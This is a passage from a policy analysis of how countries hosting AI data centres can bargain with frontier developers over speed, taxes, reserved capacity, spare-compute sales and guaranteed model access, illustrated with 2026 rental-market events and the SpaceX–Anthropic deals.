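The most a host can charge for speed is what delay would cost the developer. If a site will run one year sooner than the developer's next-best site and is otherwise identical, choosing it gains the developer at most about $550 million per 100 MW, or $5.5 billion per gigawatt if value scales linearly. If the host and developer split that gain equally, as in the earlier bargaining model, the host gets only half of it.

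Spread over twelve years at 6%, $550 million comes to about $66 million a year, or less than 3% of the site's revenue in its first full year. Any cost to the developer from extra taxes, cheap capacity for local users and guaranteed access to models counts towards the same ceiling.

The most a host can charge for speed falls when a rival can build almost as fast. If the next-best site would open three months later, the model's figure for the delay is $178 million. The gap between the Emirates and the United States is two months, for which a proportional share of $550 million is about $90 million. If both sites would open on the same day, neither host could charge extra for speed.

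Speed explains less of the Emirates' lead than the Carnegie study suggests. In the model, an Emirati site is worth about 3.5% more than an American one, or roughly $350 million, and the two-month speed advantage accounts for only about a quarter of that. Other differences, presumably including tax, must explain most of the rest, though the model discounts by whole years and handles gaps of a few months poorly. Speed matters far more between Texas and Germany, where the gap is eighteen months.

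Even when several countries can connect data centres to the grid quickly, each can demand favourable terms if developers want more capacity than all of them combined can connect. A developer that refuses the terms is left with a slower site, because other companies have taken the fast ones. How long this advantage lasts depends on demand for AI and on how quickly other governments reform their grids.

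Linear scaling is a simplifying assumption. A country that can connect 100 MW in two years may need much longer to connect a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant, and on-site turbines are harder to use at that scale. But a developer that needs a gigawatt in one place has fewer alternatives, which could raise the price per megawatt.

Some governments give up much of this value before they start negotiating. India offers a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign operators that serve customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as the site would gain by opening a year earlier. The tax holiday in effect compensates companies for a year's delay, which would probably cost India less to remove.

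### Training sites and inference sites

Companies can choose where to train a model more freely than where to run it for users (inference). For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud providers, about why the most powerful chips were concentrated in the United States. Developers elsewhere could usually send training work to American data centres with little loss of performance. Inference tends to stay closer to users because distance delays the answer, which is annoying in a voice assistant, for example. According to the Carnegie study, this delay is unimportant for most current uses of AI but will probably matter more for robots, self-driving cars and live translation. Privacy laws also keep some inference, and occasionally training, inside a country.

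Inference capacity tends to be built near users, so a country with many users can expect to attract some. Its neighbours can too, however, and each site is fairly easy to replace. Training doesn't need to be near users. If only a few countries qualify to host it, each can ask the developer for more at the start. Once training ends, though, the developer can copy the weights out of the country and train the next model somewhere else.

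Merchant thinks few countries will qualify to host training because it requires more trust than inference. A model may develop dangerous abilities during training, before anyone has tested it. The United States would need confidence that the host could keep foreign spies out and would not use its legal power over the site against American interests. The difference in trust is probably smaller than Merchant suggests, since a thief could also steal the finished weights from an inference site. However, a training site also exposes unreleased models and the methods behind them.

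The United States has good reasons to trust Australia as a host for data centres. Australia hosts Pine Gap, a joint intelligence facility, and belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Washington has certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own. Australian law also requires data centre operators to report security incidents and lets the government intervene in serious ones, whereas Merchant describes American security expectations as largely voluntary. Australia also has plenty of land and sunshine. Merchant rules out Britain as a host because electricity is expensive and land is scarce, and New Zealand because its generating capacity is limited.

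Australia's remaining rival is Canada, which has land, hydroelectric power and much the same claim to American trust. If a developer can choose between two equally trusted hosts, neither can demand much in return for that trust. Merchant argues that Australia should move first, because early investments will determine where AI models are trained for decades. Buildings and power lines last that long, but the chips, which make up most of the cost, last only four years in the Carnegie model.

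Merchant also says that companies mainly choose sites by how soon they can get power, but doesn't estimate how long that would take in Australia. Australia may be slow to connect a large site despite its sunshine and empty land. In June 2026 the Carnegie study found no major AI chip cluster publicly known to be operating there. It projected that Australia's planned gigawatt-scale sites would at best match what industry leaders had built years earlier. Copyright may be another obstacle, since in October 2025 the Australian government ruled out an exception for AI training.

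If Australia became a training host, it would have to settle its terms before approving the sites, because threatening to close one later would damage the trust that led developers to train there.

### What else a host can ask for

Brazil's Redata law suspends taxes on data centre equipment for five years. In return, according to TaiyangNews' *Brazil Senate Ties Data Center Tax Breaks To Renewables*, operators must use clean or renewable electricity, limit their water use, and invest in Brazil an amount equal to 2% of the value of the equipment they buy under the scheme. They must also direct at least 10% of their capacity to the Brazilian market. The law took effect in September 2026 and penalises companies that don't comply (Senado Notícias' *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026)).

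Reserved capacity may be worth less than it sounds. Mayer Brown (2025) noted that an earlier version of Redata left the definition of "capacity", and the method for measuring and verifying it, to later regulation. The definition matters because ten per cent of a site's AI chips would be worth far more than ten per cent of its floor space, which could contain old storage servers. Unless the rules also set a price, an operator could comply by selling a tenth of its capacity to Brazilian companies that would have bought it anyway. The reservation also covers only machines, so it gives Brazilians no right to use an American model on them.

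A host state can also require information from data centre operators. Norway makes them register with the government and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud providers could do much more to help regulators by securing models against theft, keeping records of large customers, verifying what those customers do, and cutting off those that break the rules. Banks already perform similar checks to prevent money laundering.

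A cloud provider needs no new technology to know who pays the bill and how heavily each customer uses the chips. It can probably use this information to tell a large training run from inference and estimate how much computation the run took. It would need access to the customer's code and data to tell which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

Inspecting a model more closely requires the developer's cooperation, and developers often refuse because they fear someone will steal the weights. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) describes a possible solution in which inspectors examine the model in a secure enclave, a sealed-off group of machines inside the data centre, without taking the weights away. The hardware proves which software it is running, and existing techniques can confirm that an answer came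 from the claimed model while adding only about 1% to the computation.

An enclave would need tens to a few hundred chips. Two hundred would be about 0.4% of the chips in a 100 MW data centre like the one in the Carnegie model. The Future Society points out that a developer whose weights are already in the data centre would accept an enclave there much more readily than sending the weights to a separate government facility.

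### Safety rules and the competition for investment

The Future Society lists, but does not endorse, arguments that hosting a lot of compute would strengthen Europe's safety rules. According to these arguments, developers that depend on European data centres would have more reason to comply, and Europe would have a firmer legal claim over models trained there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also suggest in their 2024 paper that a host could require audits of algorithms and data before training begins.

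Access to customers probably gives a large market like the EU more bargaining power than hosting data centres does. A developer can build its next data centre outside Europe, but it can't replace a market of roughly 450 million people. Hosting adds the most bargaining power when a developer trains a model in Europe but never sells it there, for example because it keeps the model for its own research. The EU's AI Act mainly targets models that companies place on the European market, so a rule attached to the data centre could cover models that the Act may miss.

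A smaller country's market gives it less bargaining power, and developers can escape its rules by choosing another host. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight through cloud providers needs wide international adoption, because AI work could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. Training is the easiest work to move and the stage at which an audit could prevent the most harm.

Saudi Arabia has considered offering to give up jurisdiction over some data centres on its soil. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow "data embassies", private data centres that operate in Saudi Arabia under a foreign country's law (Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025)). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* describes three kinds of hub. A foreign state would run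 the first, approved organisations would run the second under that state's law, and local companies would run the third under the jurisdiction of a designated foreign state. Safety rules could still apply at these sites, but Saudi Arabia would not set them.

Analysts quoted by Computer Weekly saw the draft as a way to obtain American chips that export controls then kept out of Saudi Arabia. The concession may have been unnecessary, because in May 2025, before the draft became law, the United States dropped those controls and Nvidia announced a deal to ship 18,000 advanced chips to the country.

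Brazil attached real obligations to its tax breaks, but critics call the environmental safeguards vague and worry about the land of Indigenous and other traditional communities, as MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026) reports. None of the obligations described above concerns the safety of AI models.

There is no clear case yet of a government making a frontier developer submit a model for inspection in return for permission to build. Because delay is expensive, the safety conditions a host could realistically impose are probably those that don't hold up the site for long. Customer checks, incident reports and a small enclave would take up little capacity and need not postpone the opening. An approval process that delayed the site by six months would cost the developer around $275 million per 100 MW, enough to make it choose a country with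 faster approval. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose offering fast approval to projects that meet set criteria, such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. A host could add safety conditions to those criteria, so that developers that accepted them would open sooner than those that refused.

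## Selling spare capacity and holding a share of the world market

A state may have more computing power than it needs, either in its own data centres or in those where operators have reserved capacity for it. It can rent the surplus to a developer for money or in exchange for something else, such as access to models. The state's chances of making a deal depend on how badly the developer needs chips and how easily the developer could rent them elsewhere.

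### Where spare capacity comes from

Data centres take years to build, so their owners have to guess how much demand there will be when they open. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which merged into SpaceX in February 2026, built very large ones in and around Memphis for its Grok models. Alderson suggests in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026) that demand for Grok fell well short of projections, which left xAI with spare chips to rent out.

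Demand also rises and falls during the day. In spring 2026 Anthropic's busiest hours were 1pm to 7pm GMT, when Europeans and Americans are both at work, and it counted usage in those hours more heavily against subscribers' limits. Those hours are 11pm to 5am in Brisbane, so a data centre built for Australian office workers would be nearly idle when Anthropic most needed chips, while one built for Portuguese office workers would be busy.

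Some capacity becomes spare when developers move to newer chips, or finish training one model before they are ready to start the next. Regulation can also free capacity. After the November rule on remote access, some operators cut off their Chinese customers, and the head of one small cloud company estimated that perhaps 1 GW of compute would return to the market, according to a TechCrunch article that InternetUA (2026) published in Ukrainian.

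Nobody can store unused computing time. Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that a country can keep reserves of oil and gas but can't stockpile the output of AI models. Gas left in the ground is still there next year, but when a chip sits idle, that computing time is lost and the chip still gets closer to being obsolete. Customers can sometimes postpone a job until chips are free, but this only delays the demand.

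A seller of spare computing capacity is under pressure to agree quickly, because an idle chip earns nothing. Installed chips also cost little to run. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips needs about 2 kW, including its share of the data centre's other equipment, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 20 cents an hour. Comparable chips rent for several dollars an hour. An owner with no other customer is therefore better off accepting any price above the running cost than refusing. If a state kept 100,000 chips idle while it held out for better terms, and the market rent was $6 an hour per chip, it would lose about $14 million a day. A developer that is turning customers away also loses money during the delay, but it can use the time to look for another seller.

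### Firm and interruptible sales

A firm contract gives the buyer the use of certain chips for a fixed period. In an interruptible sale, the seller can take the chips back at short notice and usually charges less. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps developers find chips to rent, divides the market by contract length. Short-term rentals last less than three months and often use leftover capacity. Contracts of three months to about three years serve smaller AI companies. Frontier developers dominate the longest contracts, which run for four or five years and each cover 50 MW, 100 MW or more. About 24,000 GB300s can run on 50 MW.

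Developers like these long contracts because they secure a lot of capacity at once and come with a say in the cluster's design. Sellers can use the contracts to borrow money for construction. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to be sure of having chips later, although buyers normally expect a discount for a longer commitment.

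A frontier developer would therefore value firm capacity much more than interruptible capacity, especially for serving customers, who expect a model to answer even when the host country's own users are busy. It could still use interruptible chips for jobs that can stop and restart, such as small experiments or producing training data, but it is unlikely to promise years of guaranteed access in return for chips it might lose at short notice.

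A state often finds it hard to commit its spare computing capacity to a buyer because it expects to need that capacity itself. Suppose a country has 500 MW of data-centre capacity and uses 300 MW, leaving 200 MW spare. If its own use grows by 20% a year, it will need 360 MW after one year, 432 MW after two and 518 MW after three. It can promise a developer 140 MW for one year or 68 MW for two, but nothing for five years unless it builds more data centres or rations its own users. Most of the 200 MW is therefore suitable only for short contracts, which give a developer little reason to make a lasting promise in return.

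### The shortage of 2026 and the price cuts that followed

For most of 2026, almost anyone with chips could rent them out. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though the H100 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some customers were dividing up their clusters and subletting them. Tunguz (2026) reports that the cloud provider CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Tunguz also quotes OpenAI's finance chief on giving up projects for lack of compute.

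The rental market began to weaken in November. In *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) reports that SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

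On December 3 the same publication reported, in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, that brokers had seen AI start-ups quietly reselling capacity. According to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), one well-known start-up was doing this despite earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, and rents on some long leases had fallen by 30–40% within a few weeks.

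It is too early to call this a glut, because November's cuts reversed only part of a steep rise in rents. The data company Ornn puts the rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, at $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months before. SemiAnalysis reports a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. Musk says that rents are rising sharply for big clusters with fast connections between chips and falling for smaller, slower ones (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026)). His claim needs some caution because he is selling capacity on big clusters, but it fits with SpaceX's own price cut, which was for small ones.

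The market went from no spare chips to discounts in about eight months, but a data centre takes two years or more to build. This should worry governments, because a state that starts building during a shortage can't know whether the shortage will last until it has capacity to sell.

### SpaceX's sales to Anthropic and Google

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Alderson puts the capacity at 300 MW and about 220,000 chips. The deal let Anthropic lift the extra limits it had put on subscribers at peak times. In June Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October to use about 110,000 chips (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google*, 2026).

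If those chip counts are complete, Anthropic was paying

$1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $7.80 per chip-hour,

over three times the March price of an H100. Rents had risen since March, and some of the chips were probably better than H100s, but much of the difference looks like a premium for a very large block that was available at once.

SpaceX's compute rental business has kept growing. By November, Anthropic was paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, according to New York Times reporting cited in Kitson's *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (2026). Renting compute to Anthropic and Google now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). An unnamed customer was due to start paying another $1.11 billion a month on December 1, according to Insider Monkey's *SpaceX Says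 a Mystery AI Customer Adds $1.11 Billion a Month*.

These contracts are less firm than their end dates suggest. Either side can end Anthropic's original agreement with 90 days' notice. Google can leave on the same notice from 2027, as Kowalski notes in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026). Alderson calculates that the two original contracts would take about 18 months to repay the roughly $40 billion SpaceX spent on the data centres, but 90 days of rent from both customers comes to only about $6.5 billion. SpaceX was probably willing to take that risk because it could find other tenants or use the chips for Grok. A small state with one customer would be more exposed. If it had accepted model access as part of the payment, it might also lose that access when the customer left.

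### Whether sellers obtained model access

There is no public evidence that SpaceX received anything but money. The passage on Anthropic in its share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), covers the fee, the capacity and the notice period but doesn't mention access to Anthropic's models. A seller can evidently supply a large part of a developer's compute during a severe shortage without getting a say in who may use the models. But SpaceX may never have asked for one. It is an American company with its own models, and its staff can buy Claude like anyone else, so it has much less reason than a foreign government to want guaranteed access.

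The big cloud providers come closer to having both. Parekh's earlier post, *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill*, lists Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers from a draft prospectus, including $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. All three companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers and received Mythos early through Project Glasswing. However, they also invest in Anthropic and bring it many customers, so it is impossible to tell how much their chips contributed. Their position also did not keep the models running on their services after the June 12 directive. Microsoft's older arrangement with OpenAI, which combined investment and computing power with rights to OpenAI's models, is a clearer precedent for an exchange.

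Tunguz expects scarcity to make developers reserve their best models for their most profitable or strategic customers. If so, a supplier of compute might get better treatment without any formal guarantee, but it could lose that treatment once chips became plentiful.

### The comparison with oil exporters

Leicht asks whether any country can become an "AI oil state" that sells computing power to the world. Before trying this, a government should know what it needs at home, for which Leicht describes four thresholds.

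The lowest threshold is enough compute for specialised inference, which covers work that is too sensitive or important to send abroad or that needs very fast answers, such as running a power grid. For this, the security of data centres matters more than their size. A much higher threshold is enough compute for all domestic inference. This protects a country from a sudden interruption, but it can be expensive, and the country still has to import new chips and models. A third threshold is enough compute to train specialised models, for instance on confidential military or industrial data. This may take more or less compute than all domestic inference, depending on how efficient inference becomes.

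The last threshold is training frontier models, which also takes exceptional staff. Leicht wrote in 2025 that every ambitious attempt to catch up with the leading developers had failed, except perhaps xAI's. xAI has since rented much of its computing power to its competitors.

A country that goes beyond its own needs could gain four advantages, in Leicht's view:

- It could earn a good return from large rental contracts.
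- With a big enough share, it could restrict supply and push up prices, perhaps under cover of "necessary repairs".
- In a serious conflict between the United States and China, it could switch sides and take its chips with it.
- It could rescue a country that had fallen behind in AI and needed compute urgently, much as Qatar gained diplomatic influence when Germany had to replace Russian gas.

SpaceX has already demonstrated the first of these. Switching sides would work only once, and the more plausible a switch looks, the less willing Washington will be to export the chips. Rescuing another country may suit a small seller best, because a government that has just lost access to American services has fewer alternatives than Anthropic or Google and could run published models on the rented chips.

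Leicht suggests that a state would need a share of about 5% to influence the market, since a major oil power in the 2010s had around 5% of world production. That is a low bar, because Canada and Iraq each produced about that much late in the decade and neither could move the world price for long alone. Saudi Arabia had more influence because it produced about 12% and deliberately kept some wells idle so that it could raise production quickly. A state that kept chips idle for the same purpose would waste part of their working life, whereas oil left in a well can still be sold later. Leicht says compute might need a smaller share than oil because customers have no stocks to use when supply stops, or a larger one because sellers have no organisation like OPEC. Even at 5%, Leicht thought the United Arab Emirates was almost the only middle power with a chance.

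Leicht mainly warns against building a moderate amount of computing capacity without deciding what it is for. Most national plans in 2025 aimed at 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years. Leicht calls this range "No Man's Land", because a country in it pays more for electricity and regulation than its competitors and has only small, irregular amounts to rent out. During the 2026 shortage, customers were eager to rent even small lots of old chips, which seemed to contradict the commercial part of this warning. But when prices began to fall, small clusters were among the first to get cheaper, as Leicht's argument would predict.

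### What 200 MW is worth

The country with 500 MW falls inside that range. Its data centres would hold about 370,000 H100-equivalents if they were filled with chips like the ones Anthropic first rented from SpaceX. How much its 200 MW surplus matters to the world market depends on how fast that market grows.

Europe 2031 takes the AI Futures Project's forecast of 300 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030 and extends it to 373 GW in 2031. By Europe 2031's own figures, producing the chips for that much compute would use more than 40% of what the world's EUV lithography machines could produce from 2026 onwards. That is a large share, so the calculation is worth repeating for a world with only 100 GW.

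| World AI compute in 2030 | Share of a seller with 200 MW | Capacity needed for a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 300 GW | 0.07% | 15 GW |
| 100 GW | 0.2% | 5 GW |

Even if the forecast were cut by two-thirds, the small seller would need 25 times as much surplus to reach 5% of the world market. If it withdrew all its chips from the market, nobody else would notice a change in price.

A single buyer might notice this country's 200 MW surplus, however. The 300 MW that allowed Anthropic to end its restrictions at peak times was only 1.5 times as large. In the Carnegie study's model, a full 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, so 200 MW would earn nearly $5 billion a year. Five years of that revenue would be about 3% of the $750 billion that Parekh says Anthropic's compute could cost in the coming years. A supplier of that size would merit a meeting with senior managers, but Anthropic could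 replace it given time. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows how quickly it can find other suppliers.

In a shortage, a small seller can offer speed. If its chips are already running in one place with fast connections, a developer can use them this month instead of waiting a year for a new site. The offer is worth most before competitors' data centres open, so the state should have its terms ready before the shortage comes. It should also expect to give up the capacity for several years, even if that means building more for its own users.

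### Targets for Europe

Europe is large enough to aim for a substantial share of world capacity. Shamir and Negele recommend that the EU set its target as a percentage of that capacity, and suggest 15% by 2030. The European Commission's plan was to triple the EU's data centre capacity, but the EU's share would still fall if capacity elsewhere more than tripled.

If the world reaches 300 GW, the 15% target would be 45 GW. Each of the EU's planned "AI gigafactories" is to have at least 100,000 chips, or about 200 MW with recent Nvidia chips, so 45 GW is roughly 225 gigafactories. If the world reaches only 100 GW, the target falls to 15 GW, or 75 gigafactories.

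Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have about 17.5 GW of capacity in 2031 under present policies. Its share would rise from around 5% now to 8% in 2028, then fall to slightly below 5% as other regions built faster. In an ambitious alternative, Europe reaches 15% in 2031, which would take about 56 GW. Since chip factories are already producing as much as they can, nearly all of the increase would have to come from other regions' shares, mostly that of the United States. Reaching the target would therefore depend partly on negotiating with Washington, which licenses chip exports and might prefer to keep the chips at home.

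The default forecast is uncertain. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to have nearly all the world's AI compute by 2030, whereas Europe 2031 leaves about 15% for everyone else. The forecasts may differ partly because they count American companies' data centres abroad differently. This matters for bargaining because if American companies own most of the data centres in Europe's share, Europe would have the powers of a host but no capacity of its own to sell.

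Even if Europe reached 15% of the world's compute, the United States would still have about 60%. *Europe 2031* is surely right that a company or country would hesitate to restrict the access of a continent with half the world's compute, but Europe's most ambitious scenario reaches less than a third of that share.

### Whether hosts could restrict supply together

OPEC's members have at times raised the oil price by agreeing to pump less. Several hosts could together try the same with compute. Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale projects totalling over 23 GW that the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil have announced. That would be about 6% of world compute in 2031.

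Restricting supply pays only if the price rises enough to make up for lost sales. To take 1% of the world's compute off the market, a group that holds 5% has to idle a fifth of its chips, and the rent on the rest must rise by 25% for the group to break even. This calculation ignores running costs, which are small.

| Group's share of world supply | Part of its chips it must idle | Rise in rent needed to break even |
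|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 15% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

OPEC produced about 40% of the world's crude oil for much of the 2010s. The hosts outside the United States, China and Europe would together have about 10% of compute in 2031, or 15% if Europe is included.

Nobody has a good estimate of how strongly rents respond to supply, but the November rule on remote access allows a rough one. The rule may have returned 1 GW to the market, perhaps 2% of the world's total. By Ornn's index, rents for B200s and H200s fell by about 9% and 16% from early November. Even if the rule caused the whole fall, which is unlikely, a 1% change in supply moved rents by 5–8%. At that rate, a group with 10% of the market would lose money by restricting supply, and one with 15% might just break even. Washington could also easily undo a restriction, since this one American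 rule may have released five times as much compute as the country in the example has to sell.

American cloud providers, which own most of the world's AI compute, could also fill part of the gap from other sites and would earn higher rents by doing so. They own many of the data centres in the host countries too, so a host government would first have to force them to switch off chips.

Members would be tempted to cheat, as OPEC's are. A member that secretly ran its idle chips would collect nearly the full rent on them, and the others would find it hard to tell, because it is easier to count data centres than to see how busy their chips are. An oil producer that keeps to its quota still has the unsold oil, but a host's idle chips will be worth much less by the time the agreement ends.

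Dependence on the same chip supplier is probably the greatest obstacle. Nearly all the hosts rely on Nvidia, whereas OPEC's members never had to buy their oil wells from the countries they were pressuring. If Washington blocked further exports to a group with 10% of the world's compute, the group's share would fall to about 3% within a year at recent growth rates. Washington could also offer one member extra chips to leave.

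Hosts would do better to agree on terms than on quantities. Suppose two countries each offer a site identical to the invented one, which is worth $100 million a year to a developer whose next-best option leaves it with $70 million. If the countries compete, they will undercut each other until the price is barely above the $10 million that the land and electricity could earn in other uses. If both insist on terms worth $25 million, the developer still gets $75 million and has no reason to go elsewhere. The terms could include reserved capacity for local users or a minimum notice period before a service ends. Such an agreement leaves no chips idle, and tax laws and building permits are public enough for each country to check that the other is complying.

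The best site outside the group now sets the ceiling, which is still $30 million. For most developers that site is in the United States, so the hosts' joint bargaining power depends on how long American power grids and local opposition delay new data centres.

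## Trading compute for guaranteed access to frontier models

In a compute-for-access agreement, a state supplies or hosts data centres for an American developer. In return, the developer guarantees the state's firms and citizens access to its frontier models. In most proposals the guarantee is a parity clause, which promises foreign users the same models as users in the United States, at the same time and on the same terms. As far as is publicly known, SpaceX received only money when it sold Anthropic a great deal of compute. A government has more reason to ask for access to the models, because its firms and citizens could suddenly lose it.

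### Three versions of the proposal

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, described the simplest version of this trade to the podcast 80,000 Hours in June 2026. The host country provides a data centre site and gets it running quickly, ideally with American companies paying for construction, and the developer uses it for inference. In return, the developer promises in writing to release its models in the host country whenever it releases them in the United States. Leicht would ask for parity only in the commercial market, because parity in government contracts involves national security and is much harder to negotiate.

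Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, wants middle powers to insist on more in return for hosting secure data centres: equal commercial terms for their companies and comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson suggests that countries could also support these demands by using frontier AI so widely that developers would lose a lot of money by cutting them off, or by buying large stakes in the developers once these go public, in return for guarantees.

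*Europe 2031* recommends building tens of gigawatts of compute in Europe with public and private capital. American providers would help build it, but the sites would stay subject to European law and the providers would have to guarantee Europe access to frontier models. The Netherlands, Germany and France would also form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which could use its members' positions in the supply chain to demand access or safer models.

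These proposals come from a small circle. Davidson cites Leicht. Maximilian Negele co-wrote both *Europe 2031* and the RAND Europe paper that recommended strategic indispensability. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate analyses would be.

### Why a developer might agree

A developer that is short of inference capacity has to turn customers away, so it will offer more for a site that opens early. Leicht thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt within one to two years could probably get parity of access in return, since a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months. Few countries can build that fast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect Britain, South Korea and Germany to take roughly three years or more, even for a site a tenth of the size.

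An early draft of *Europe 2031* suggests special zones in which governments would cut permitting from two years to three months. That would help, but the Carnegie estimates already leave out most of the planning stage. Germany would also have to connect sites to the grid much faster.

The Future Society notes that a given share of compute also probably gives a country more leverage when chips are scarce. By that reasoning, the steep rise in rents during 2026 helped countries hoping to make such a deal, and November's cuts reversed only part of that gain.

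Developers may also have political reasons to build abroad. Leicht mentions local opposition to American data centres, a possible national backlash against AI, and the risk of keeping all inference capacity in one country. Davidson argues that foreign sites would strengthen developers against their own government. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Grimm's *Building liberal compute* makes a similar case for Europe and adds that the Emirates look less safe as an alternative since Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres.

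The political argument seems weaker than the commercial one. An American company must obey American orders wherever its chips are, and Anthropic can hardly threaten to move abroad when most of its compute is in the United States. A foreign site would mainly give it an ally in the host government.

A promise of parity is normally easy for a developer to keep, because it wants to sell its models abroad anyway. The promise becomes hard to keep when chips run short or the US government objects, which are the situations a host is worried about.

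### What the contract has to settle

A parity clause protects foreign users only against being treated worse than Americans. Leicht pointed out in the interview that Anthropic would not have broken such a clause by switching off Fable 5 in June, since Americans lost the model too. Mythos 5 was different, because American organisations got it back before foreign ones did.

Leicht doubts that hosting inference is enough to secure access to restricted models like Mythos. Foreign companies would also have to meet security standards, probably set in Washington, that cover their links with China. The interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a report in Wired that the June directive was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had Chinese ties. Merchant notes that Australian organisations were also left out of the first round of Project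 Glasswing and joined only when Anthropic expanded it.

The contract must also define what counts as a release. OpenAI, for example, first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. If only general releases count, a developer could serve selected American firms for months and owe the host nothing. The host would want its rights to begin as soon as any American company can use the model for ordinary business. The contract also needs a rule for updates, since developers regularly replace and retire their models. It might require them to keep each model available for a year after its successor reaches the host's market.

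Reserved capacity should be a share of the site's total computing power, recalculated whenever the operator installs new chips. Otherwise the operator could upgrade nine-tenths of the site and leave local users with the old machines. Merchant wants a price ceiling for Australian businesses. A simpler rule would be to charge them no more than American customers of the same size.

To protect access in a crisis, the contract could list users whom the developer must serve first, such as hospitals and grid operators, and require the developer to give several months' notice before withdrawing a model. A local copy of the weights would also help, because it could keep running if the connection to the United States failed. Merchant calls such copies a depreciating asset, since every new version requires another transfer. The host should also ask who holds the encryption keys, because a developer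 that holds them may be able to disable the copy from abroad.

The guarantee of access should outlast the developer's use of the host state's compute. Either side can end Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. A host state that accepted the same terms could lose both its customer and its access to the models in the same quarter. It might ask for access to continue for two years after the developer leaves.

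### What a developer cannot promise

A developer can promise not to choose to favour American customers, but it can't promise to disobey an American export order, and its lawyers will insist on a clause that excuses it from doing anything US law forbids. A private contract therefore can't remove the US government's power to restrict access. After the June directive, the Oxford Internet Institute observed that access to frontier AI can become "a question of geopolitical discretion overnight".

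The contract can, however, say what the developer will pay when an order arrives. Suppose the host charges a gigawatt site an extra five cents per kilowatt-hour for as long as local users lack a model that Americans have. If the site runs at full power all year, that comes to

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $440 million.

The host's utility could collect the surcharge with the electricity bill, without going to an American court. But the developer would be insuring the host against decisions the developer doesn't control, so it would offer less elsewhere in the contract. Washington might also see the surcharge as a penalty for obeying American law, and retaliate.

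Merchant proposes that Australia negotiate with the US government, the developers and the cloud providers, because each controls something the others can't promise.

Merchant wants an agreement with the US government that names access to frontier AI as a priority and exempts Australia from export controls on models. The precedent is AUKUS, under which the United States certified Australia's export controls and then allowed much defence trade without licences. Congress gave that exemption a basis in law, which makes it harder for a president to end than a memorandum. An exemption for AI models would have to extend to letters like the one Anthropic received in June, because BIS's ordinary rules let it suspend licence exceptions without notice.

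Developers would promise the Australian government the same capabilities that American agencies get, timely releases, versions that run on classified networks, and no unreasonable restrictions on use. They would also promise not to give Australian businesses lower priority than American ones on capability, timing or price. These terms would set a minimum for companies' own contracts.

Australia can bargain with cloud providers over planning approvals and grid connections. Merchant would make both depend on commitments from the providers about capacity, continuity and price for sensitive work. The government has published its expectations of data centre companies and is turning them into mandatory standards, but as of August 2026 they included no such commitments.

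Leicht prefers agreements with developers to agreements with the US government, because Washington can reopen its agreements over any unrelated quarrel. A developer with a written commitment and a large investment in the host country would have good reason to lobby for an exemption from US restrictions. The draft of *Europe 2031* is more pessimistic. In its scenario, the United States rations AI in 2029, and developers complain privately but say nothing in public because they need the government's goodwill and can sell the same capacity elsewhere.

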